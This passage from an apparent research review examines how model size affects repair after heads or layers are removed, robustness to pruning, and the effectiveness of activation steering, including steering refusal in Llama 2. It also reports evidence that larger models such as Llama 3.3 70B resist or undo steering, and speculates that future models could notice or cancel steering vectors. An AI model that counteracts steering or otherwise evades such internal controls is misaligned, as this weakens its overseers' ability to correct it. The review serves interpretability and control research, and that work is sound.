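Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison in four OPT models, an older family from Meta, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the share left after release rose with size. In the largest model it slightly exceeded 100%, so suppression became a little stronger after the damage. This supports the result for release. It supports the decline in total repair less strongly, because the comparison leaves out the backup response and because both the smallest and largest OPT models still repaired a substantial amount of damage when the researchers removed heads step by step.

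The results are clearer for quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, so the heads keep working but less accurately. Larger models generally repaired less of this damage. After 4-bit quantisation of the retrieval heads, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% at 410M to 91% at 12B in Pythia, with some variation in between, and from 41% to 98% across the OPT models. The 410M Pythia model repaired 45% of this damage, compared with more than 100% after ablation, so the kind of damage matters as well as the amount. Two mid-sized Pythia models never reached the intended deficit, even with 40 and 170 heads quantised.

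For pruning, the researchers removed half of all eligible heads. They generated up to 200,000 random selections and kept the three that included the most of the ten strongest retrieval heads. With these selections, repair stayed positive but fell as the models grew. With ordinary random selections, repair stayed near zero and showed no trend, perhaps because the pruning had also removed many of the potential backups.

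A developer who tests a compression method on a small model could therefore underestimate its effect on a large one. The experiments simulated compression and always spared the copy-suppression heads, so they don't show how much this matters for compressed models in actual use.

### How far the result reaches

These results come from one retrieval task, built from 30 sentence templates, in models of at most 12 billion parameters. The relationship between model size and repair might be different for arithmetic or for refusing to answer.

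The choice of heads also matters. Gupta and colleagues identified retrieval heads by a single score based on where a head attends at two positions in the sentence. This gave 98 heads at 410M, 27 at 1B and 389 at 12B. They also counted two copy-suppression heads in every model. If suppression in large models is spread over more heads, some of its release will appear under B instead of R. The total repair would stay the same, so the choice of heads affects the explanation more than the main finding.

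Models with equal deficits may still be damaged unequally, because D counts only what the removed heads add directly to the score, and those heads also supply information to later components. If more components in a large model rely on that information, their losses count as negative backup. A low B can then mean either that few backups respond or that many other components break. The blocking experiments suggest that breakage contributes.

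### Whether less repair makes a model easier to control

Less repair helps someone who wants to weaken a behaviour by removing heads. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, about three quarters of the removed contribution shows up as harm in the 12B model, compared with none in the 410M model. When there is less repair, a head's direct effect better predicts the effect of removing it, at least on average and for this task.

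This advantage is limited, though. The small net response in large models may come from larger changes that mostly cancel out, and a different prompt could upset that balance. An operator may also have to find more heads, because the 12B model uses many for retrieval. A model that is easier to alter in this way is also easier to break, since accidental damage reaches the output just as easily as deliberate damage.

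### Removing whole layers

Two 2024 studies suggested that larger models tolerate damage better. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, but the models generally kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, and those with more layers held up better. This comparison favours deeper models, because a single layer is one twelfth of the layers in GPT-2 small but only one forty-eighth of those in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 was also more robust than Pythia, and Lad and colleagues suspected that this was because of GPT-2's dropout and smaller layers.

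In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison by removing equal fractions of each model's layers. They cut out the block of layers that changed the residual stream's direction least, then trained the model a little more. Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, until they had lost 45–55% of their layers. The limit was about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Larger and deeper models were generally more robust, but robustness differed more between model families than between sizes. Gromov and colleagues suggest that small models may have had more training relative to their size, which would leave them fewer redundant parameters.

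More recent results are mixed. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces removed layers with a simple linear map that imitates them, and searches for the layers whose removal does the least harm. The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 35%.

| Model | Intact | About 25% of layers removed | About 37.5% removed |
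|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 47.1 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 69.8 | 59.9 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.4 | 61.2 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.0 | 59.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.8 | 66.8 | 59.8 |

Among the first four models, larger size does not reduce the loss, and the 14B model loses the most points at both levels. The 27B model does best, but its architecture is different, with most layers using a form of attention that needs less computation.

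Some models can also lose many of their attention heads and MLP channels with little drop in performance. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze the model's weights and trained an adjustable gate for each head and channel. They tested several models, including Qwen3-32B, and performance on downstream tasks fell by as little as 1% with 20% removed. The gates can also amplify the remaining components, so the results partly reflect how well an optimiser can make a model compensate. They don't show that a large model would compensate by itself, or that it would lose less performance than a small one.

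Even a large model can't work properly without some of its parts. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing certain single layers from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters sharply reduced their performance in mathematics and coding, while summarisation remained largely stable. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), disabling three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B turned its answers into garbled characters.

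Whether a layer looks unnecessary also depends on the test. Su and colleagues found that the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B mattered least for predicting Wikipedia text but were essential for MMLU. Removing a quarter of the layers, chosen by how little they mattered for Wikipedia text, reduced MMLU scores to roughly the level of guessing, while removing deep layers instead left the scores at 67–68%.

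### More spare parts, less repair

A model can lose less when a head is removed and still repair less of the damage, as an invented example shows. A small model has five heads that each add 1 logit to the right answer and a later head that subtracts 1, for a lead of 4. A large model reaches the same lead with 40 heads that add 0.1 each. Removing one of the five heads from the small model takes away 1 logit, but the later head then subtracts only 0.2, so the lead falls to 3.8. Removing one head from the large model takes away 0.1 logits and no other head compensates, so the lead falls to 3.9. Removing ten heads from the large model takes away 1 logit, the same as in the small model, and the lead falls to 3.0.

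In terms of the earlier comparison with living systems, the large model has passive redundancy and the small one has same-run compensation. Passive redundancy can grow while same-run compensation shrinks, and there is some evidence that this happens in real models.

Part of it concerns depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each middle layer turns the residual stream in Pythia models, and found that the angle shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They argue that most layers make similar, partly independent estimates and that the model averages out their errors:

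1. With ℓ layers, each contributes an error of about 1/ℓ.
2. Independent errors partly cancel, so together they grow to √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ.
3. Near its best value the loss rises with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth falls as 1/ℓ.

A fit to about 200 Chinchilla models gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, consistent with the predicted 1.

Averaging also helps explain the mixed pruning results. If each of 20 similar layers supplies a twentieth of the total change, removing one shifts the result by 5%. With 80 layers the shift is 1.25%, and because the loss grows with the square of the shift, the damage is 16 times smaller. But removing a quarter of the layers shifts the result by 25% in both models. Averaging therefore protects deeper models better when a fixed number of layers is removed, but not when a fixed fraction is. This fits the first four models in the pruning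 table, but it doesn't explain why Gromov and colleagues found that larger and deeper models did better at equal fractions.

Some layers don't belong to the group that averages. Su and colleagues divided models into pairs of neighbouring layers and called a pair critical if removing it more than doubled perplexity, a measure of prediction error. They found 4 critical pairs out of 14 in Qwen3-1.7B and 3 out of 20 in Qwen3-14B, usually including the earliest pairs. If the number of essential layers stays about the same as models get deeper, a layer picked at random is less likely to be essential in a deeper model.

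Evidence also suggests that late layers depend little on one another. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers contributed, even though those layers mattered as much for the current prediction as earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues also found that layers in a shallow and a deep Qwen model matched best at the same relative depth, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar under-use of depth in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

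Width adds another kind of spare capacity. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, removed one attention head and turned another head in the same layer up or down to replace it as well as possible. Their measure is

S = 1 − (remaining change in the output) / (change after simple removal)

so 0 means the substitute is useless and 1 means it is perfect. With the best available substitute, the average S rose from 0.27 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 0.32 at 3 billion, 0.37 at 7 billion and 0.44 at 14 billion. Larger models offer more heads to choose from, but S also rose, from 0.16 to 0.27, when the researchers allowed only two candidates.

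In small models they trained, Chen and colleagues found that doubling the width raised S from 0.19 to 0.25, while doubling the depth from 9 to 18 layers lowered it from 0.24 to 0.22. A researcher can use this capacity by adjusting the substitute, but the model can't use it by itself because heads in the same layer can't react to one another.

A researcher who knows which components to remove can still change a model's prediction, even if the model has spare ones. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) counted how many components, mostly single neurons and channels of attention heads, it takes to account for 90% of a prediction. Across twelve models, the number of parameters varied 56-fold but the number of components needed varied only about 11-fold, although it ranged from 76 to 208 among three models with about a billion parameters. Removing the top-ranked components changed the prediction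 in all twelve models, while removing the same number at random did not. As models grow, random damage is therefore less likely to hit the components behind a given prediction, but the prediction still depends on them just as much.

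## Whether steering gets weaker or stronger with size

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether larger models are easier to steer. In the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families, the larger models responded less well to steering. Beaglehole and colleagues found that newer and larger models responded better, but a later study of the same 512 concepts had more success with an 8-billion-parameter model than with either of two 70-billion-parameter models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers made their steering vectors, how they chose the steering strength α, and whether they scored a model at its best strength or across a range of strengths.

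### The conflicting studies

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests steering on three sizes of Llama 2. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) compares two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model family. The 512 concepts come from a paper by Beaglehole and colleagues, published in *Science* in February 2026. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) summarises that paper. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reuses the concepts with a better method for making steering vectors. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* covers five sizes of Pythia.

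| Study | Models | Behaviours | Method | Choice of strength | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 chat: 7B, 13B, 70B | Refusal | Difference of averages, one layer at a time | Average length of the differences between paired examples | Change in the probability of the target answer, at the best layer | Weaker in larger models |
| Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo 2: 7B, 32B | Unfaithfulness, toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy | Four methods, all layers | Same ten values for both models | Success, coherence and diversity combined | 7B better in 8 of 16 comparisons, 32B in 2, unclear in 6 |
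| Beaglehole and colleagues | Open models, including Llama and DeepSeek | 512 concepts, such as fears and moods | Directions from a trained classifier, nearly all layers | Separate for each model | Best answer at any strength tried | Newer and larger models more steerable |
| Davarmanesh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 and 3.3 70B | The same 512 | Improved version of the same method | Separate for each model | Best answer at any strength tried | 95% at 8B, 73–86% at 70B |
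| *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* | Pythia: 160M to 6.9B | 23 word pairs, such as hot and cold | Difference of averages, one layer at a time | Natural length of the vector | Change in the probability of the target word | Weakest at 160M, no steady rise after 410M |

### The Llama 2 curve

Ali and colleagues summarise their results with a formula:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the largest effect of steering at any layer. The formula gives an effect of about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for 13B and 0.08 for 70B. Nearly all of the decline is therefore between 7B and 13B, even though the 70B model has more than five times as many parameters as the 13B model.

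Ali and colleagues fitted the curve, which has three adjustable numbers, to three models. It can pass through any three points that drop and then level off, so a close fit is no evidence that the decline is exponential. Outside the range they tested, the curve can also give impossible values. For a model with 1 billion parameters, y would be 1.66, but a probability can't change by more than 1. However large the model, y never drops below 0.081, and that minimum is based on a single 70B model.

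The measurements still show a weaker effect at 70B than at 7B. Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through each model, which leaves about 19 later layers in the 32-layer 7B model and 48 in the 80-layer 70B model. If later layers cancel part of what earlier ones add, as Patrawala and colleagues observed in ordinary runs, 48 layers could cancel more of the vector than 19. But more layers may not produce more total change, because Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found that each middle layer does less in deeper Pythia models.

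A simple test would be to try a stronger vector on the 70B model. If it had the same effect as the original vector had on the 7B model, the larger model could still be steered, but it would need the stronger vector. Ali and colleagues list this among the next experiments to run, along with adding the vector at several layers.

### Effects near a ceiling

Equally strong steering can also look weaker when its effect is measured in probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and steering raises or lowers the logit of the first by 1.

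| Probability before steering | After raising the logit by 1 | After lowering it by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% (+23.1 points) | 26.9% (−23.1 points) |
| 95% | 98.1% (+3.1 points) | 87.5% (−7.5 points) |
| 99% | 99.6% (+0.6 points) | 97.3% (−1.7 points) |

The push on the logit is the same in every row, but its visible effect is more than ten times smaller in the last row than in the first. If the larger Llama 2 models assigned higher probabilities to their answers before steering, they would seem harder to steer even if their logits moved as much as those of the smaller models.

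The table also matches Ali and colleagues' finding that, in all three models, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it. They suggest that post-training had already moved the models close to maximum refusal, leaving more room to decrease it than to increase it. Measuring logits would largely remove this ceiling effect and show how much of the trend across the three sizes comes from the models' starting points.

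### Why equal strengths can be unequal doses

Deshpande and colleagues steered both OLMo 2 models at the same ten strengths, from α = 0.1 to α = 1.0. They used 100 prompts per concept and let the models write up to 256 tokens, longer than in most steering studies. A language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the target concept, and a separate model rated coherence. They also measured how varied the vocabulary was, then combined the three scores with a harmonic mean.

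The larger model had a lower combined score in 14 of the 16 combinations of concept and method, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of those. It scored significantly higher in the other two. The smaller model also expressed the target concepts more strongly on average, so the result doesn't depend on including diversity in the score. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to OLMo.

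These may still have been different doses for the two models, because what matters is the length of the added vector relative to the activation:

relative push = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖v‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the steering vector and the activation. Suppose a vector of length 1 enters a stream of length 20 in one model and 40 in another. At α = 1, the push is 5% of the activation in the first model and 2.5% in the second. One of the four methods in the OLMo comparison scales every vector to length 1, so it doesn't adjust for such differences.

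Steering at every layer can have the opposite effect. Each layer adds another vector to the stream, so a deeper model receives more vectors at the same α. In a test on the 7B model, Deshpande and colleagues used steered text to train a classifier that detects answers unfaithful to a source document. They scored the classifier on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With α = 0.7 at all layers, it scored 0.697. Steering at only one layer required α = 9, about thirteen times as much, to reach almost the same score, 0.692.

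So the OLMo result holds for the steering strengths tested. If the best strength for the 32B model is near the edge of that range or outside it, the comparison would underestimate how well an operator could steer that model.

Natural differences in scale between model families can be even larger. Davarmanesh and colleagues used steering vectors of length 1 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, but applied them with strengths of 0.55 to 1 in Llama and 6 to 9.5 in Qwen. The strengths differ by about a factor of ten, although the Qwen model has less than twice as many parameters.

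### How better vectors changed the ranking

The 512 concepts fall into five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts in a subject, and people who love a particular place. To make a vector for a concept, Beaglehole and colleagues collected activations on a few hundred short statements. Half of the prompts began with an instruction to play a part, such as that of someone afraid of marriage. A classifier called a recursive feature machine then learned to tell the two halves apart. It measures which directions in activation space change its output most, gives those directions more weight, and trains again. The strongest direction after several rounds becomes the steering vector.

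Davarmanesh and colleagues found two weaknesses in this procedure. The first was that earlier work always took the activation at the same token, one of the few formatting tokens that end every prompt. The best token to use depended on the class. In Llama 3.1 8B, one token made 75% of fears and 73% of moods steerable, while another made only 10% of fears but 99% of moods steerable. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, at each layer, the token that attended most to the instruction. This raised the average across all five classes from 49.3% to 78.2%.

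The second weakness was that the classifier treated all prompts with the instruction as equally good examples. An instruction to act like someone afraid of snakes should strongly affect an answer about one's greatest fear but hardly affect one about the colour of the sky. Replacing the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention paid to the instruction raised the 8B model's average again, to 94.8%.

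| Model | Yes-or-no labels | Attention labels | Attention labels, three times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2% | 94.8% | No average reported |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.0% | 72.5% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 83.0% | 85.9% |

The 8B model falls between the two 70B models with yes-or-no labels and beats both with attention labels. With the original choice of token, it scored 49.3%, which would have made it look much less steerable than either. Changing only the method moved its score by 45 points.

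In the table, neither newness nor size has a consistent effect on steerability. Llama 3.3 70B is newer than Llama 3.1 70B and has the same number of parameters, but it did worse with yes-or-no labels and better with attention labels. The statement in *Science* that newer and larger models were more steerable does not separate these two properties, which often go together.

The new ranking may not mean that small models are easier to steer. Davarmanesh and colleagues studied the choice of token in detail on the 8B model, so their method may suit it especially well. They also tried ten steering strengths on that model and eight on Llama 3.3 70B, and counted the best answer each time. But the extra attempts probably matter little, because the yes-or-no method's average on the 8B model stayed at about 78% when they gave it the longer range of strengths.

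The effect of size also depends on the behaviour being steered. With yes-or-no labels, Llama 3.1 70B did much better than the 8B model on personas (90% against 63%) and somewhat better on experts and places, but worse on fears (57% against 73%) and moods (92% against 99%). Studies that each tested only one behaviour could therefore reach opposite conclusions about size.

### Larger models may need more examples

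Wider activations can make a steering vector harder to estimate. For the usual difference of averages, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose the concept shifts the average activation by a vector of length s, and each of the d coordinates also varies randomly between prompts with standard deviation σ.
2. With m prompts in each group, the difference between the two averages has an error of variance 2σ²/m in every coordinate.
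3. The errors in all coordinates together have a length of about σ√(2d/m).
4. The cosine between the estimated vector and the true direction is therefore about s / √(s² + 2dσ²/m).

Doubling d has the same effect as halving the number of prompts. With the invented values s = 1, σ = 0.1 and m = 200, the cosine is 0.84 at 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.74 at 8,192 dimensions, the width of the 70B models. Tripling the number of prompts raises the 0.74 to 0.89.

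This would put large models at a disadvantage in any study that uses the same number of examples for every size. Deshpande and colleagues, for example, made the vectors for both OLMo models from 128 pairs. With attention labels, tripling the data raised Llama 3.1 70B from 72.5% to 84.3%, which fits the explanation. With yes-or-no labels, however, the same increase barely helped that model and slightly hurt Llama 3.3 70B, so more examples may only help when the labels are good. The calculation also assumes that a concept shifts activations by the same distance in both models. A larger model that represents the concept more strongly would need fewer examples.

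### One layer or many

Studies that steer one layer also have to find the right one. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested a vector meant to make Gemma 2 2B answer Paris where the right answer was London. At the middle layer, a common default, the vector had no effect on the completions. At layer 22 of 26, it made the model write that Big Ben is in the heart of Paris. Steering a small OLMo model also failed at the middle layer and worked at a later one.

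The layers useful for steering may be in different places in larger models. Davarmanesh and colleagues estimated where each concept is active by counting how often attention from the chosen token to the instruction was unusually high. In Llama 3.1 8B, the counts were highest in a broad band from layer 5 to layer 20. In the larger models, they were generally high in only a small part of the network, towards the front in Llama 3.3 70B and towards the back in the Qwen models. A researcher who steers at the same relative depth in every model could therefore miss the useful layers in some of them.

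Ali and colleagues avoided this mistake by testing every layer, but they steered only one layer at a time. That is one of 32 layers in their smallest model and one of 80 in their largest. In Davarmanesh and colleagues' tests, steering all layers worked best for the 8B model and steering about 70 of 80 worked best for Llama 3.3 70B, although steering half of the layers worked nearly as well. If a concept's effect builds up over many layers, a single-layer test captures less of it in a deeper model.

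### Small gains in Pythia

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* counts more of its 23 word pairs as steerable as the Pythia models get larger, until the number levels off. The measured effects of steering change less regularly with size.

| Pythia model | Pairs counted as steerable | Average rise in the target word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 6 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 7 | 0.022 |
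| 2.8B | 9 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 9 | 0.037 |

The paper describes a roughly 3.4-fold rise from the smallest to the largest model. But the 410M model had already reached that level, at 0.038 compared with 0.037 for the 6.9B model.

The number of steerable pairs rises more steadily because it is based on a different measure. For each layer, the paper applies the model's final matrix to the intermediate activation and checks how often the top word is the right answer. A pair counts as steerable if this accuracy exceeds 10% at any layer. A model that hasn't learned the answers can hardly pass this test. In Gemma 2 2B, the accuracy was at most 17% on prompts the model itself answered wrongly, and 47–95% on those it answered correctly. Part of the growth from 5 to 9 pairs may therefore come from larger Pythia models having learned more facts.

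In larger models, the accuracy score better predicts which concepts will respond to steering, even though the average effect has stopped growing. The score's rank correlation with the actual effect of steering rose from 0.42 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.86 in the largest.

Accuracy in Qwen2.5 1.5B also predicted how well the same pairs would steer in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Pairs that respond poorly in one model mostly respond poorly in the other. This supports the view that steering depends less on model size than on the choice of concept, at least for single-word answers in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

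### The usable steering window

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that the range of usable steering strengths narrows as models grow. The strengths that Davarmanesh and colleagues used offer some indirect support for this. They generally chose a lowest strength that visibly changed the answers and a highest strength that made the text incomplete or incoherent. Dividing the highest by the lowest gives a rough measure of how wide the usable range is, whatever the scale of the model's activations.

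| Model | Strengths used with attention labels | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55–1.00 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40–0.58 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44–0.58 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6–9.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15–21 | 1.4 |

In both families, the larger models have the narrower range. The larger Llama models need less strength per layer than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model needs more, so neither lower nor higher strength alone explains the narrowing. This evidence is weak because Davarmanesh and colleagues picked the values by hand to get good coverage, not to measure a window, and used one range for all 512 concepts. A range that suits every concept in a class is a poor guide to the window for any one of them. They also steered nearly all layers, and steering a few well-chosen layers might allow a wider range.

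If steering works over a narrower range of strengths in larger models, that would explain much of the conflict between the studies. Suppose a researcher tries ten strengths on each of two models, and steering works at six of them in the small model and at two in the large one. If the researcher keeps the best answer for each question, both models score 100%, but averaging over all ten strengths gives the small model 60% and the large one 20%. Davarmanesh and colleagues kept the best answer, following the procedure of Beaglehole and colleagues, while Deshpande and colleagues compared their two models across the whole range. Keeping the best answer measures whether someone can steer the model after trying several strengths, whereas the average depends on how many of those strengths work.

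Which score matters depends on the use. A researcher testing what a model can be made to do can try twenty steering strengths and take the best result. A company that steers millions of conversations needs one strength that works on nearly all of them. Such a strength is hard to find at any model size if the best one changes with the prompt, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found.

The window has other limits besides coherence. As Deshpande and colleagues increased the steering strength, the answers to different prompts became more alike in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept. A single answer can still read well, so testing answers one by one would miss this. Answers also mostly got shorter in the 7B model and longer in the 32B one.

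### Steering against prompting

Prompting can also change a model's behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' tests on two small Gemma 2 models, no form of activation steering beat a good prompt without doing more damage. *Mind the Coherence Gap* suggests that this isn't limited to small models. It covers Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using ten goals and 30 prompts for each. Plain instructions were about the best method overall. Used alone, Auto Steer, a steering tool from the company Goodfire, lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and still produced the target behaviour less strongly than plain instructions did. Combining it with a prompt worked better than steering alone.

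*The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to repeat the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration on an open model, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. Even after careful tuning, steering with SAE latents worked less well than an instruction in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation.

Deshpande and colleagues found a task where steering can do better than prompting. Developers need examples of bad answers to train detectors, but well-trained models rarely produce them. The researchers generated one set of examples by steering OLMo 2 7B and another with prompts written to elicit bad answers, then trained a detector on each set. The scores below again range from 0.5 to 1.

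| Behaviour to detect | Detector trained on prompted examples | Best detector trained on steered examples | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness to a source | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Hallucination | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

Steering had 28 attempts at each behaviour and prompting had one, so the best steered run has an advantage from selection alone. Selection could easily explain the tiny gain on hallucination, but it is less likely to explain the gain on unfaithfulness, where two thirds of the steered runs beat prompting. Runs that expressed sycophancy or unfaithfulness more strongly tended to produce worse detectors, probably because the text had become less coherent and more uniform.

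None of these comparisons establishes whether the gap between prompting and steering grows with model size. The gap could grow even if steering worked equally well in all models, because more capable models tend to follow instructions better. Large models would then look less steerable if steering were measured only against prompting, even though their internals were no harder to change.

Steering also has uses that prompts can't easily replace. UC San Diego reports that steering improved a model's translations of Python code into C++. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that it can bring out behaviours that a model's training makes hard to reach with a prompt. Because the model reads its prompt, prompting is also a poor way to hide something from it, such as the fact that it is being tested. For these purposes, steering needs to work well enough in the largest models, but it doesn't need to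 work better than prompting.

### Steering the most capable models

Most of the evidence on size comes from models with at most 70 billion parameters. Beaglehole and colleagues included some of the largest open models, such as DeepSeek, but couldn't test closed models such as Claude, according to UC San Diego. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which the companies behind closed models don't give to the public. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether trends in open models continue in the most capable models.

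*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* cites work at Anthropic by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The concepts were concentrated in the middle and later layers. The directions had causal effects on the model's behaviour, so steering still worked in one of the leading models of 2025. But the result covers only one model and one kind of concept, so it doesn't show whether a smaller Claude would have needed less steering strength or had a wider range of strengths at which steering works.

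*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* is more pessimistic about future models. It cites McKenzie and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes returns to its original task in the middle of an answer. Meta released that model in December 2024, and the post notes that it wasn't at the frontier even then. If such a model already shows some resistance to steering, the post argues, researchers shouldn't rely on steering in plans for much stronger ones. It compares this with models' awareness of being tested, which by its account went from first signs to a problem needing a dedicated organisation in a year and a half.

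The comparison is a reason for caution, but it doesn't support a forecast. A model can notice a test from clues in the text, and more capable models should be better at that. Noticing a vector added to the residual stream is a different ability, and cancelling it requires yet another. How quickly models get better at noticing tests is therefore weak evidence of how quickly they will get better at noticing or cancelling vectors. The post recommends better experiments on larger models. The most useful ones would compare several sizes of one family, find the best layers and strengths for each size separately, and report how far the strength can vary before the effect disappears or the text breaks down.

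## Whether models correct themselves while being steered

A language model can counteract a steering vector in two ways. Within one forward pass (the computation that produces a single token), later layers can cancel part of the vector, much as they compensate for a removed component. Over a whole answer, the model can also respond to what it has already written, because each token it generates becomes part of its input. For example, if steering has turned an answer about closets into one about cooking, the input to the next pass includes the plainly off-topic text.

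This second kind of recovery doesn't require the model to detect the vector. The layers before the steered one process the off-topic words exactly as they would if someone else had written them.

### Restarts in Llama 3.3 70B

In a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, McKenzie and colleagues call a model's recovery from irrelevant steering endogenous steering resistance (ESR). They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or calculate compound interest, and steered every generated token with an SAE latent unrelated to the question. For each question, they excluded the 100 latents most active in unsteered answers. Where the latents had labels, they also excluded the more abstract half, because models have more trouble recognising abstract steering as abnormal.

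The steering strength was calibrated for each latent so that first attempts would average 30 out of 100, compared with about 91 without steering. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts and counted a new one only where the answer explicitly started over, with words like "wait, that's not right". A response shows ESR if it contains a restart and the last attempt scores higher than the first.

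Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. About half of the restarts improved the answer, giving an ESR rate of 3.8%. The other four models (Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2) restarted in at most 1.2% of responses, and their ESR rates were below 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered responses.

In one example, Llama was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a latent for positions of the human body. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The score rose from 0 to 75. The second attempt still brought in Snell's law, a law of optics, so the steering still had some influence.

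The result holds with other judges and without SAEs, but it depends on steering strength. Four other judge models also ranked Llama 3.3 70B highest, and steering it with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave an ESR rate of 3.6% in 278 responses. When McKenzie and colleagues applied the same strength to all latents, restarts peaked at 2.7%, at a strength slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

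### What triggers a restart

To test whether restarts required the steering vector itself, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama 3.3 70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers as the opening of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% of cases after the shortest openings and in 11.3–13.5% after longer ones. The steered model restarted in 2–3% of its answers to the same questions. Restarts improved the answer about half the time in the steered model and about 95% of the time in the unsteered one.

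So off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in frequency because it required long off-topic openings, which excluded questions where the steered model had corrected itself early.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests why steering might suppress restarts. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's answer. When asked about it in the next turn, the model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also added a vector for bread to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. A steered Llama may treat its off-topic sentences the same way, because its activations match them. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test this.

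### Staying on topic afterwards

After a restart, the vector is still being added at every token, yet the answer often stays on topic. One explanation is that models tend to continue in the way a text has been going, so a few on-topic sentences lead to more. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 ESR episodes, scoring only the continuation:

| Condition, all under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
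| No opening | 8.7 |
| On-topic opening written without steering, as long as the corrected passage | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The borrowed opening accounts for about 22 points of the 46-point gain. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or from some internal response to the vector. Selection could also explain part of it, because an ESR episode by definition ends in an improved attempt. The natural continuations were therefore selected for success, while the continuations of the borrowed openings were not.

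There is some evidence that specific latents in Llama contribute to self-correction. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 latents whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, and ESR from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random latents with similar activity did not reduce ESR.

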